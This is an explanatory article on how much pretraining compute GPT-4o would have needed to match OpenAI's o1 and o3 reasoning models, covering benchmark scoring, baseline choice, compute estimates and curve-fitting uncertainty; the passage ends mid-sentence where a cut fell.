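# How large was the jump from GPT-4o to o1 and o3, measured in pretraining compute?

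## The models, the tests and the unit of measurement

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are large language models that write out their reasoning, often at length, before they answer a question. GPT-4o, the company's main model before them, answers more or less directly. The newer models scored far higher on tests of mathematics, science and programming. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, reports that GPT-4o solved about one problem in ten on a hard American school mathematics exam, and o1 about three in four. Most of that gain came from a new kind of training and from letting the model think for longer, and little came from the older method of training a bigger network on more text.

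Several observers have nonetheless tried to estimate how many times more computation GPT-4o's original training would have needed for it to score as well as o1 or o3. Their answers differ widely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, arrived at roughly 10 times on some benchmarks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared the gain with what a "GPT-6" would have brought, at a time when no model of that name existed. A jump of two version numbers suggests a factor well above 10.

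### The models and their training

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a short word or part of a longer one) at a time. In pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage of training, the developer runs a huge amount of text and other data through the network in batches. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the network predicts the next token slightly better.

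Researchers measure pretraining compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb puts it at about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, apply the rule to a model with 13 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, and get 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 8 × 10²² FLOP. For GPT-4 they use a figure of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 250 times as much. Because the numbers vary so widely, researchers usually compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

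OpenAI released GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, in May 2024. GPT-4o had pretraining and the usual tuning to follow instructions, but no reasoning training. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 in December. OpenAI announced o3 the same month and released it in April 2025.

Reasoning training sets the o-series apart. It is mostly reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The model attempts a problem whose answer a program can check, writing out a chain of thought, the intermediate steps between question and answer. The training algorithm then makes chains like those that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI says that o1 learned through this process to catch its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that isn't working.

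Every token in a chain of thought takes computation at inference, the stage when someone runs the finished model. The inference budget is the number of tokens or samples, or the amount of money, that a model may use on one problem. OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy on the mathematics exam against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and separately against the compute used for thinking. In both plots, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. A score for o1 is therefore incomplete without the inference budget used. Unless it stated otherwise, OpenAI tested o1 at the highest inference compute setting.

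### Four tests and their scoring

Most comparisons of GPT-4o with its successors use four tests. A program can grade all four, so they are cheap to run. Being gradable by a program also makes them similar to the problems used in reasoning training, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks as a group tend towards the kind of task reasoning models do best.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a high-school exam set by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). The MAA invites students who did well on two easier contests, and the top scorers go on to the national olympiad. According to the MAA's *2024 American Invitational Mathematics Exam (AIME) I & II*, entrants have three hours to answer 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 000 to 999. The MAA awards one point for each correct answer and doesn't penalize wrong ones, but a blind guess has only a one-in-a-thousand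 chance of being right. The MAA sets two versions a year with different questions, so the 2024 exams have 30 questions in total, and each question changes the combined score by 3.3 percentage points.

OpenAI reports AIME results in more than one way, and any estimate based on them depends on which is used. Pass@1 is the average share of problems the model solves when it gives one answer to each. For a consensus score, the model answers each problem many times and submits its most common final answer; cons@64 uses 64 samples. If 20 of the 64 samples give the right answer and the wrong answers are spread over dozens of different numbers, the model scores 31% on that problem under pass@1 and 100% under cons@64. If one wrong answer appeared 25 times, the cons@64 score would be zero.

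On the 2024 AIME, o1 scored 74.4% with one sample per problem (pass@1) and 83.3% with a majority vote over 64 samples (cons@64). GPT-4o scored 9.3% and 13.4% on the same measures. OpenAI also sampled 1,000 answers per problem from o1, ranked them with a separately trained scoring function, and reached 93%. The three o1 scores span about 19 points, and the two higher ones required roughly 64 and 1,000 times as many tokens as the lowest.

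GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology with four-option multiple-choice questions. They come from a larger set of 448 that specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. On the full set, people who have or are working towards a doctorate in the relevant field score 65%, while clever people from other fields score 34% with web access and more than half an hour per question. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes Diamond as the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-specialists got wrong.

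Inspect Evals' *GPQA* page, which documents a widely usable version of the test, gives an example question. The test-taker must choose which of four energy differences would let an observer tell apart two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. A short-lived state has no exact energy, and the uncertainty for the shorter-lived state here is less than 10⁻⁶ electronvolts. Only the largest option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, exceeds that uncertainty.

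The score is accuracy, and guessing gets 25%. GPT-4o's 50.6% by pass@1 is about a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and o1's 77.3% is about seven tenths. Scores are also noisy because the test has only 198 questions. Inspect Evals gives a standard error of 3.4 points for a model scoring 65%. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls the test "clearly saturated", and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page now lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Saturation has little effect on a comparison of GPT-4o with o1, because both scores are in the middle of the range.

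Codeforces is a website that runs live programming contests. Contestants write a program for each problem, and the site runs it against test cases under time and memory limits. Regular contestants have a rating on a version of the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The scale has no maximum and no natural zero, and only differences between ratings are meaningful. Under the standard formula, a player rated d points above another has odds of 10^(d/400) to 1 of finishing ahead.

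For *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI's researchers simulated Codeforces contests. They used rounds from Division 1, the site's upper tier, held in December 2023 and in 2024, so that every problem was newer than the models' training data. GPT-4o earned a rating of 808, in the 11th percentile of human competitors, o1-preview 1,258 (62nd) and o1 1,673 (89th). The 865-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 corresponds to odds of about 145 to 1 that o1 would beat GPT-4o in a contest. Such ratings depend on the choice of contests, however. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) gives o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, a rating of 1,923 in the easier Division 3 rounds and 1,492 in combined Division 1 and 2 rounds. That difference of 431 points is nearly as large as the 450 points between GPT-4o and o1-preview.

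SWE-bench Verified tests software repair with 500 problems, each taken from a real issue, typically a bug report, that developers resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue. The marking program then runs tests that the model never saw. Some failed on the old code, and others already passed and are rerun to check whether the edit broke anything else. An issue counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the score is the share of issues resolved.

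In OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the problems with the best of several scaffolds, which are programs that let a model search files and make edits. The choice of scaffold can affect the score more than the choice of model. On a related set of problems, the older GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold.

OpenAI has since stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and explains its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or about a sixth of the whole test. Part of the gap between a good score and 100% therefore reflects faulty marking. Newer models could also recite some of the original fixes from memory.

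### Compute-equivalent gain

These scales have no common unit. Ten points on the AIME are three questions, while ten points on GPQA Diamond are about twenty, some of which a model could get right by guessing. A Codeforces rating is not a percentage. Davidson and colleagues had the same problem when comparing unrelated improvements to language models. They proposed converting every gain into training compute, because earlier research had found that a model's general ability rises quite regularly with the compute used to train it.

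They called the result the compute-equivalent gain. For the models here it is

compute-equivalent gain = C_equivalent / C_base

where C_base is the pretraining compute of the non-reasoning model, GPT-4o, and C_equivalent is the pretraining compute at which a non-reasoning model of the same family would match the reasoning model's score. The word "multiplier" means the same thing.

Suppose a family of non-reasoning models gains ten points on a test with every tenfold increase in pretraining compute, scoring 30% at 10²³ FLOP, 40% at 10²⁴ and 50% at 10²⁵. Reasoning training then raises the 10²⁴ model's score from 40% to 47%. Those seven points are seven tenths of the gain from a tenfold increase, so pretraining alone would have needed 10^0.7 ≈ 5 times the compute to match that score. C_equivalent is therefore 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, C_base is 10²⁴ FLOP, and the gain, the ratio of the two, is 5.

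Suppose instead that the same family gains only two points per tenfold increase in compute. The seven points then correspond to 10^3.5, or about 3,200, times the compute. Reasoning training has added exactly as much to the score as before, but extra pretraining now helps less. A very large multiplier can simply mean that extra pretraining hardly helps at all. Davidson and colleagues had this problem with Minerva, a Google model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text. By a straight-line calculation like the one above, that training was equivalent to 5 times the compute on one set of school mathematics problems and 1,700 times on a harder set. They thought some of their figures for Minerva were implausibly high and suspected that the straight-line assumption was the cause.

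The paper appeared in December 2023, nine months before o1-preview. It covered additions to finished models, such as web browsing, calculators and better ways of choosing among several answers. Most scored above 5 and some above 20, while the extra training typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original run. The method closest to o1's was chain-of-thought prompting, which only asks a model to think step by step. It scored above 9 on many benchmarks with one family of Google models. A second calculation, with models from Anthropic, gave only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight benchmarks, and Davidson and colleagues dismissed the eighth figure as meaningless. They attributed the lower scores to the tasks being less mathematical and to the Google models having been trained on too little data for their size.

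A developer can make progress with a larger training run or a better method, so forecasters who extrapolate from the growth of training runs need to know how much the better method adds. This also matters for regulation because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, rules that apply only to very large training runs would miss a cheap addition that improves a model as much as such a run would. They also caution that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an improvement as useful overall as five times the compute, since more pretraining tends to help with nearly everything, while many additions help in only one area.

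Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain, so the toy model with 10²⁴ FLOP and a gain of 5 has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A second newsletter from Epoch AI illustrates this with a graph of ability against training compute on a logarithmic scale, where a better method shifts the whole line to the left. This assumes that the old and new lines are parallel, which they may not be. In one experiment that Epoch AI cites, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

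When the lines are not parallel, the size of the gain also depends on how it is defined. Davidson and colleagues note that it could equally be defined as the compute that the improved method saves at a fixed score. If the improved models in the toy example gained 15 points per tenfold increase in compute and the ordinary ones gained 10, an improved model would reach the old 40% with 10^(7/15) ≈ 2.9 times less compute, but an ordinary model would still need 5 times more to reach 47%. The question about GPT-4o is how much more compute the ordinary model would have needed, so the answer in this example is 5.

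## Choosing the scores and training-compute figures to compare

Calculating the compute-equivalent gain requires a score for GPT-4o, a score for the reasoning model and an estimate of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, which OpenAI has not disclosed. OpenAI has published several scores for each model, and some differ by enough to change the answer.

### The scores

The table uses pass@1 wherever OpenAI published it. It has two columns for o3 because the version OpenAI previewed in December 2024 and the one it released in April 2025 have different scores.

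| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o3 as previewed | o3 as released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% | 96.7% (probably a consensus score) | 92% (from a third-party table) |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% | 87.7% (probably a consensus score) | 83.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,727 | 2,706 (with tools) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% | 41.3% | 40.9% or 48.9% | 71.7% | 69.1% |

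The AIME, GPQA and Codeforces figures for GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 come from OpenAI's announcement of o1. On SWE-bench Verified, o1 scored 40.9% in its system card, the safety report published with the model, and a slightly later version scored 48.9% in results OpenAI gave developers (OpenAI, 2024). The released o3's GPQA and SWE-bench scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), and its Codeforces rating comes from charts OpenAI made for a later family of models.

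The released o3's AIME 2024 score is the least certain number in the table. AI Stats' *o3*, a page on a third-party site, lists 92% as OpenAI's own figure but doesn't mention tools (programs, such as a Python interpreter, that a model can run while it thinks). OpenAI reports 95.2% with tools, so the 92% probably comes from a run without them.

### The two versions of o3

OpenAI previewed o3 in a livestream on 20 December 2024. The preview's AIME, GPQA and Codeforces figures come from *Live blog*, in which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) copied out the charts as they appeared. The German technology site heise online reported the SWE-bench score in *OpenAI's new o3 model aims to outperform humans in reasoning benchmarks*. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored lower than the preview on all four tests, by 21 rating points on Codeforces and by 2 to 5 percentage points on the others.

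Different scoring may explain some of this. The December charts also showed o1-preview at 56.7% on the AIME and 78.3% on GPQA, and o1 at 83.3% and 78.0%. All four match the cons@64 scores OpenAI published in September, and none matches a pass@1 score. If OpenAI scored o3 the same way, its 96.7% on the AIME and 87.7% on GPQA also come from majority votes over many samples. The comparable AIME figure for GPT-4o would then be its consensus score of 13.4%, rather than the 9.3% it scored with single answers.

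The difference on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, is much larger, and scoring on those two tests cannot explain it. In the livestream, o3 scored 75.7% at low compute and 87.5% at high compute, whereas AI Stats lists 53% for the released model at medium reasoning effort. The model, its inference budget or both must have changed, so an estimate for "o3" needs to specify the version. The released version's 83.3% on GPQA is the easiest figure to interpret, because OpenAI ran the test at high reasoning effort without tools and published the result alongside those of several other models.

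### Choices that change the gap

OpenAI also released more than one version of GPT-4o. They came out in May, August and November 2024, so the September announcement must have used one of the first two. That announcement gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 9.3% in its table but 12% (1.8 questions out of 15) in its text. The November version scored 13.1% in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, an April 2025 post about a newer non-reasoning model.

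On GPQA, the November version scored 46.0%, nearly five points below the September figure. A footnote suggests that GPT-4o may have answered more questions correctly than this score shows. OpenAI usually marks multiple-choice tests with a program that finds the model's chosen letter by searching its written answer for a pattern of text. When OpenAI used another model to pick out the answer instead, GPT-4o's score rose from about 46% to 54%, while the newer GPT-4.1's score changed by less than one point. For the toy family of models in the previous section, which gained ten points per tenfold increase in compute, an eight-point gain would correspond to 10^0.8 ≈ 6.3 times as much compute.

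Using one evaluator for every model removes some of this variation. Epoch AI runs the tests itself and found that the May and August versions of GPT-4o both scored around 49% on GPQA. Its page for o1 lists 77%. That 28-point gap is close to the 26.7 points between OpenAI's own pass@1 scores. For mathematics, Epoch AI uses the OTIS Mock AIME, an imitation of the real exam. o1 scored 73% on it, close to the 74.4% OpenAI reported on the real one. The two exams have different questions, though, so a GPT-4o score from one shouldn't be compared with an o1 score from the other.

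The later version of o1, dated 17 December 2024, scored 79.2% on the 2024 AIME and 75.7% on GPQA. In the same comparison, OpenAI listed o1-preview at 42.0% on the AIME, but it had reported 44.6% in September, so scores under the same model name can differ by nearly three points. Pairing the lowest GPT-4o score with the highest o1 score gives an AIME gap of 69.9 points (79.2 − 9.3). The GPT-4.1 post lists GPT-4o at 13.1% and o1 at 74.3% in one table, a gap of 61.2 points. Taking both scores from one table is safer because OpenAI is more likely to have tested the models in the same way.

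On Codeforces, o1's rating rose from 1,673 in September to 1,891 in the December charts, which widened its lead over GPT-4o from 865 points to 1,083. Two months later, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reported 1,673 again.

A Codeforces rating isn't a pass@1 score either, because OpenAI allowed ten submissions. The rating can depend heavily on how a system chooses which programs to submit. In the same paper, o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training on programming, earned 1,807 without special selection. Discarding programs that failed the public sample tests raised this to 2,092, and a fuller method of ranking and selecting programs raised it to 2,214, a total gain of 407 points without further training. At the time of the December preview, outsiders knew little about how OpenAI calculated these ratings. In *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the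 Recent GPT Models*, the Codeforces user raoxj (2024) could find only a short passage that mentioned the ten submissions.

On SWE-bench Verified, the main complication is the scaffold, also called the agent harness. OpenAI had not trained o1-preview to run code or edit files with tools, so its researchers used Agentless, the best open-source scaffold available when they set up the test. They gave each model up to five tries to produce a valid patch (a proposed edit to the code) and averaged the pass rates of the valid patches instead of keeping the best.

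OpenAI has published two scores for o1, which are 7.7 and 15.7 points above GPT-4o's. The higher score is for the December version, which had new post-training (the tuning that follows pretraining), but the GPT-4.1 post later listed o1 at 41.0% again. OpenAI's researchers also report that o1 beat o1-preview by 8.6 points, which implies a score of 49.9% for o1, and that o3 beat o1 by 22.8 points, which implies 48.9%. One of these two differences is probably wrong.

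The released o3's score of 69.1% on SWE-bench Verified also leaves out 23 of the 500 problems, which OpenAI could not run reliably on its own machines. Counting those as failures would lower the score to 65.9%. With so much uncertainty about o1, this benchmark is a weaker basis for a multiplier than the AIME or GPQA.

### Percentage points and log-odds

Percentage points are a poor measure of progress near the ends of a scale. A model that scores 90% can gain at most 10 more points, however much it improves. Log-odds have no such ceiling. For a score p, the odds are p/(1 − p), the number of right answers for each wrong one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero.

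On the AIME, GPT-4o's log-odds are ln(0.093/0.907) ≈ −2.28 and o1's are ln(0.744/0.256) ≈ 1.07. The gap of 3.34 means the odds of a right answer rose about 28-fold. On GPQA, the log-odds rose from 0.02 to 1.23, a gap of 1.20, so the odds rose 3.3-fold.

| Step | AIME, points | AIME, log-odds | GPQA, points | GPQA, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | 35.3 | 2.06 | 22.7 | 0.99 |
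| o1-preview to o1 | 29.8 | 1.28 | 4.0 | 0.22 |
| o1 to released o3 | 17.6 | 1.38 | 6.0 | 0.38 |

Measured in points, the AIME gain from o1 to o3 is little more than half the gain from o1-preview to o1, but in log-odds it is slightly larger than that earlier gain. Much of the apparent sharp slowdown in points is due to o3 having few questions left to improve on.

This matters when converting scores to compute because test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Suppose each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds one unit of log-odds. Successive increases would then take a model from 10% to 23%, 45%, 69%, 86% and 94%. The same tenfold increase adds 24 points in the middle of the range but only 8 at the end. A straight line fitted to the middle of the range would therefore greatly underestimate the compute multiplier for a model near the top.

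Log-odds, however, magnify small differences near 100%. Moving from 28 to 29 correct answers out of 30 adds 0.73, while moving from 15 to 16 adds only 0.13. A perfect score has infinite log-odds. For a multiple-choice test, the calculation should also allow for guessing. On GPQA, rescaling the scores so that 25% counts as zero widens the log-odds gap between GPT-4o and o1 from 1.20 to 1.49.

### GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 as the baseline

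To isolate the effect of reasoning training, one would compare a reasoning model with the pretrained model it started from, but OpenAI has not confirmed which model that was for o1 or o3. Epoch AI uses GPT-4o as the baseline for both. It calls GPT-4o the "likely predecessor" of o1, but describes the o3 pairing as the most speculative in its analysis and thinks o3 may well have started from GPT-4.1.

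Using GPT-4.1 as the baseline instead of GPT-4o would make the jump to o3 much smaller. GPT-4.1 scored 48.1% on the 2024 AIME, 66.3% on GPQA and 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified. *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* quotes an independent run by Epoch AI that scored it at 67% on GPQA, with a margin of 3 points, so OpenAI's figure looks sound. The released o3 scored 83.3% on GPQA, a log-odds gap of 1.58 from GPT-4o and 0.93 from GPT-4.1. On the AIME, the gap falls from about 4.7 to 2.5.

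GPT-4.1 isn't a clean baseline either. GPT-4.1 mini scored 49.6% on the AIME, ahead of the full GPT-4.1 and of GPT-4.5, a much larger non-reasoning model that scored 36.7%. The previous small model, GPT-4o mini, had scored 8.6%. More pretraining compute can hardly be the main reason for such a large gain in a small model. Better data or tuning probably contributed, and some of the methods may have come from OpenAI's work on reasoning. If so, comparing o3 with GPT-4.1 would leave out part of the gain from reasoning research.

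The choice of baseline depends on the purpose of the estimate. GPT-4o is the right baseline for measuring the total jump to o3, whatever model o3 started from. But the multiplier then includes any improvement in the underlying model, so it would be a mistake to credit all of it to reasoning training. For o1, the total jump and the part due to reasoning training are nearly the same, provided that o1 started from GPT-4o.

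### GPT-4o's pretraining compute

The 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP figure for the original GPT-4 is an outside estimate. GPT-4o came out 14 months later, was cheaper to use and scored better on most tests, so its training compute could plausibly be similar or several times larger.

GPT-4o's size can be roughly estimated from its price, because the cost of running a model depends mainly on its active parameters, the ones it uses for each token. Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. In late 2024, GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens, while Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, cost about $3.50. If price is proportional to active parameters, GPT-4o has around 290 billion, or fewer if OpenAI was making a healthy profit margin. A range of 200 to 300 billion seems reasonable, although the number could be higher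 if OpenAI was selling below cost.

Price indicates the model's size but not how much text OpenAI trained it on. Epoch AI puts Llama 3.1 405B's training compute at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies about 16 trillion tokens if compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. Training a model with 200 to 300 billion active parameters on the same amount of text would have taken 2 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The available hardware allows a higher figure. An H100, Nvidia's common training chip at the time, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and large training runs typically achieve 30% to 40% of that. In three months, 30,000 H100s would perform 7 to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A leading developer could have had that many in early 2024, so a total of 10²⁶ FLOP is possible. But a model with 250 billion active parameters would need 67 trillion tokens to use that much compute, about four times as many as Llama was trained on.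 OpenAI could have repeated some of its data, but the lower half of the range seems more likely.

C_base is uncertain by a factor of five, from 2 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If a non-reasoning model needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match o1, the multiplier would be 15 with the lowest value of C_base and 3 with the highest. The error in C_base may partly cancel out, because GPT-4o is often one of the models used to fit the curve that gives C_equivalent.

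### The reasoning compute of o1 and o3

In its April 2025 livestream for the release of o3, OpenAI showed a graph of AIME accuracy against training compute, with the final o3 at ten times the compute of o1. OpenAI (2025) also described "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning" in its written announcement. The tenfold figure does not settle the comparison by itself, because it does not mean that o3 is simply a model with ten times as much training.

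Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, argues that the graph almost certainly counts reasoning training alone. The earliest version of o1 on the graph has about 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still scores around 25% on the AIME. If the axis included pretraining, that version would have had very little training. Even if o3 used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the low estimate for GPT-4o, the early o1 would have used 2 × 10²² FLOP. That is a quarter of what the 13-billion-parameter model in the previous section would need, yet the early o1 would score about twice as high as GPT-4o. He also points out that, if pretraining were included, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 without most of their pretraining, which would make little sense.

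The graph thus gives the ratio between two stages of reasoning training, but the size of either stage remains unknown. The best comparison You has is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with scores similar to o1's, whose reinforcement learning took roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20% of its pretraining compute. He warns that o1 was probably the larger model, which would raise the compute needed, and that OpenAI's methods may have been more or less efficient than DeepSeek's.

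Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave another hint in January 2025, when he wrote that all developers were still spending little on this stage and that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. At the rates You uses, $1 million buys about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the R1 figure, but You isn't sure that Amodei had a particular model in mind.

In estimating the compute-equivalent gain, Epoch AI assumes that the reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts. This is reasonable for o1 but much less secure for o3, which used ten times as much compute for reasoning training. If o1's reasoning training took 20% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, o3's took 200%. o3's share would be under 20% only if o1's was under 2%.

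Whether o1's reasoning training used under 2% of GPT-4o's compute depends partly on the uncertain figure for GPT-4o. If o1 used as much reasoning compute as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the shares are 3% for o1 and 30% for o3, so the assumption that o1 was under 2% fails. If GPT-4o took 10²⁶ FLOP, the shares are 0.6% and 6%, and the assumption holds. The extreme case of 200% for o3 fits better with the low estimate for GPT-4o. With the high estimate, o3's reasoning training would have taken 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A month after the preview, Amodei described companies as still working towards that level.

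The compute-equivalent gain doesn't account for the compute used in reasoning training, so if o3 used a lot of it, the gain would overstate the saving in total training compute. Suppose o3 used as much pretraining compute as GPT-4o, plus twice that amount for reasoning training. Its total training compute would be three times GPT-4o's, so a gain of 30 would amount to a tenfold saving.

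## Fitting a compute curve and reading off the multiplier

The estimated multiplier of roughly 10 comes from Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, who published *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* in August 2025. They fitted a curve to scores and training-compute figures for OpenAI's GPT series and used it to read off the multipliers for o1 and o3. The calculation is short enough to do by hand, but a modest error in the curve's slope can change the answer by a factor of several.

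### From scores to a multiplier

The method needs several non-reasoning models from one family, each with a score on the same test and an estimate of its pretraining compute. Ho and Berg fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to these points. In its simplest form, with limits at 0% and 100%, it is a straight line on the log-odds scale:

logit S = a + b log₁₀ C

Here S is the score as a fraction, logit S is its log-odds and C is pretraining compute in FLOP. The slope b is the log-odds a model gains from ten times as much compute, and a sets the height of the line. To find the compute that matches a reasoning model, one puts in that model's score and solves for C:

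log₁₀ C_equivalent = (logit S_reasoning − a) / b

Dividing C_equivalent by C_base then gives the multiplier.

The three models in this table are invented.

| Invented model | Pretraining compute | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10²³ FLOP | 18% | −1.52 |
| Medium | 10²⁴ FLOP | 38% | −0.49 |
| Large | 10²⁵ FLOP | 62% | 0.49 |

The best-fitting line has a = −24.58 and b = 1.003, so ten times the compute adds about one unit of log-odds. Suppose reasoning training then raises the large model's score from 62% to 80%. A score of 80% is 1.39 in log-odds, so the formula gives log₁₀ C_equivalent = (1.39 + 24.58)/1.003 ≈ 25.9. C_equivalent is nearly 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the multiplier is nearly 8.

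Davidson and colleagues add that every model on the curve should have the best balance of size and training text for its compute. Real model families rarely meet this condition. If the small models are well balanced and the large ones are not, the curve is too flat and the multiplier too high.

### The results for o1 and o3

Ho and Berg estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its pretraining compute to match o1-high (o1 at its highest reasoning effort setting) on GPQA Diamond. They repeated the calculation on the OTIS Mock AIME and on MATH level 5, a set of high-school competition problems. They chose these tests because they had the most data for them. They also compared GPT-4o with o1-preview, o1 at medium effort and o3 at high effort.

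The multipliers ranged from about 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. For the OpenAI models, they were higher on the Mock AIME than on MATH level 5. When Epoch AI did the analysis, it had no Mock AIME score for o1-high, the o1 model with the most thinking time.

A similar calculation for two of Anthropic's Claude models gave much the same range, but the available data didn't allow one for most other developers. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few models with both a score and a compute figure. Meta's Llama family had no clear reasoning model, and there were no compute estimates for Google's Gemini models. DeepSeek's non-reasoning model, V3, had also been trained partly on the outputs of an early version of the company's reasoning model, R1, so the baseline already included some of the benefit of reasoning training.

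Pooling the families to get more points would cause other errors because each family has its own coefficients on each test, as *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) explains in describing how researchers usually fit such curves. The paper adds that fits within one family often rest on only three to five models, and that their predictions hold only for the way that family was scaled up.

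Ho and Berg did not convert Codeforces ratings or SWE-bench Verified scores. Codeforces ratings could be fitted without a sigmoid, since differences in rating already correspond to log-odds of winning, but the fit would require ratings for several older GPT models, measured under the same rules. SWE-bench is harder to convert because a model needs a scaffold to take the test. Davidson and colleagues argue that comparing a model in a scaffold with a larger bare model makes no sense when the bare model cannot do the task. A fair curve would require testing the whole GPT series in the same scaffold.

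### Errors in the slope

The multiplier is 10 raised to the log-odds gap divided by the slope b, so a small error in b can change the multiplier a lot. The scores give a rough estimate of the slope behind the GPQA multiplier of 9. GPT-4o's 49% and o1's 77% are 1.25 units of log-odds apart, and 9 is 10^0.954. If GPT-4o lay exactly on the curve, the slope was 1.25/0.954 ≈ 1.31. The table shows the multipliers that other slopes would give for the same two scores.

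| Slope b | GPT-4o's score after a tenfold increase in compute | Multiplier for o1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 88% | 4 |
| 1.70 (30% steeper) | 84% | 5.4 |
| 1.31 | 78% | 9 |
| 0.92 (30% flatter) | 71% | 23 |
| 0.60 | 64% | 120 |

A 30% error in the slope can therefore move the multiplier from 9 to anywhere between 5 and 23. The effect grows with the multiplier, so the same error could move 100 to anywhere between about 35 and 720.

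The uncertainty is also lopsided, because a multiplier above 100 is much more plausible than one as low as 4. A multiplier of 4 would require that ten times the compute would have raised GPT-4o's score from 49% to 88%, while a multiplier above 100 would require only that it would have added 15 points or less.

Slope errors of 30% are likely with so few models. Suppose the line is defined by two models whose compute figures differ by a factor of 10, and one figure is wrong by a factor of 2. The true ratio is then 20 or 5, and the true slope is 23% lower or 43% higher than the fitted one.

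The published figures for the GPT series are at least this uncertain. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, 2.2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 Turbo, 3.8 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4o and 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5. All four are within a factor of about three of each other, so older models determine much of the slope of a curve fitted to figures like these. The usual estimate for GPT-3.5, one of those older models, is about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but it is a guess.

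The GPT-4.5 figure is probably too low. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page lists a later article arguing that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and a 2026 table from Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If both are right, GPT-4.5 used more than that. A higher figure for GPT-4.5 would flatten the upper part of the curve and raise the multipliers.

Davidson and colleagues give a real example of a slope calculated from two points. On one benchmark, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 with about ten times the compute. LATS, a program that has a model explore several courses of action before choosing one, scored 39 points higher than a simpler program. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, those 39 points equal 10^(39/15) ≈ 400 times the compute. Had GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 20 points instead of 15, the estimate would have been about 90 times.

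### The shape of the curve

A sigmoid is a reasonable choice. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested it on thousands of openly available models. They fitted curves to one period's models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of pretraining compute, then checked the curves against the next period's models. The share of new models below the sigmoid differed from the expected 98% by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for a more flexible curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

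The result gives less support to a curve fitted to a handful of GPT models. Zhang and colleagues described the highest scores that a large population of models reached at each level of compute after tuning. Among pretrained models without such tuning, a model with more compute often scored lower than one with less. They also checked only levels of compute that both periods covered, whereas reading off a reasoning model's score can mean extending the curve beyond every model in the family.

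Their sigmoid also has an adjustable floor and ceiling:

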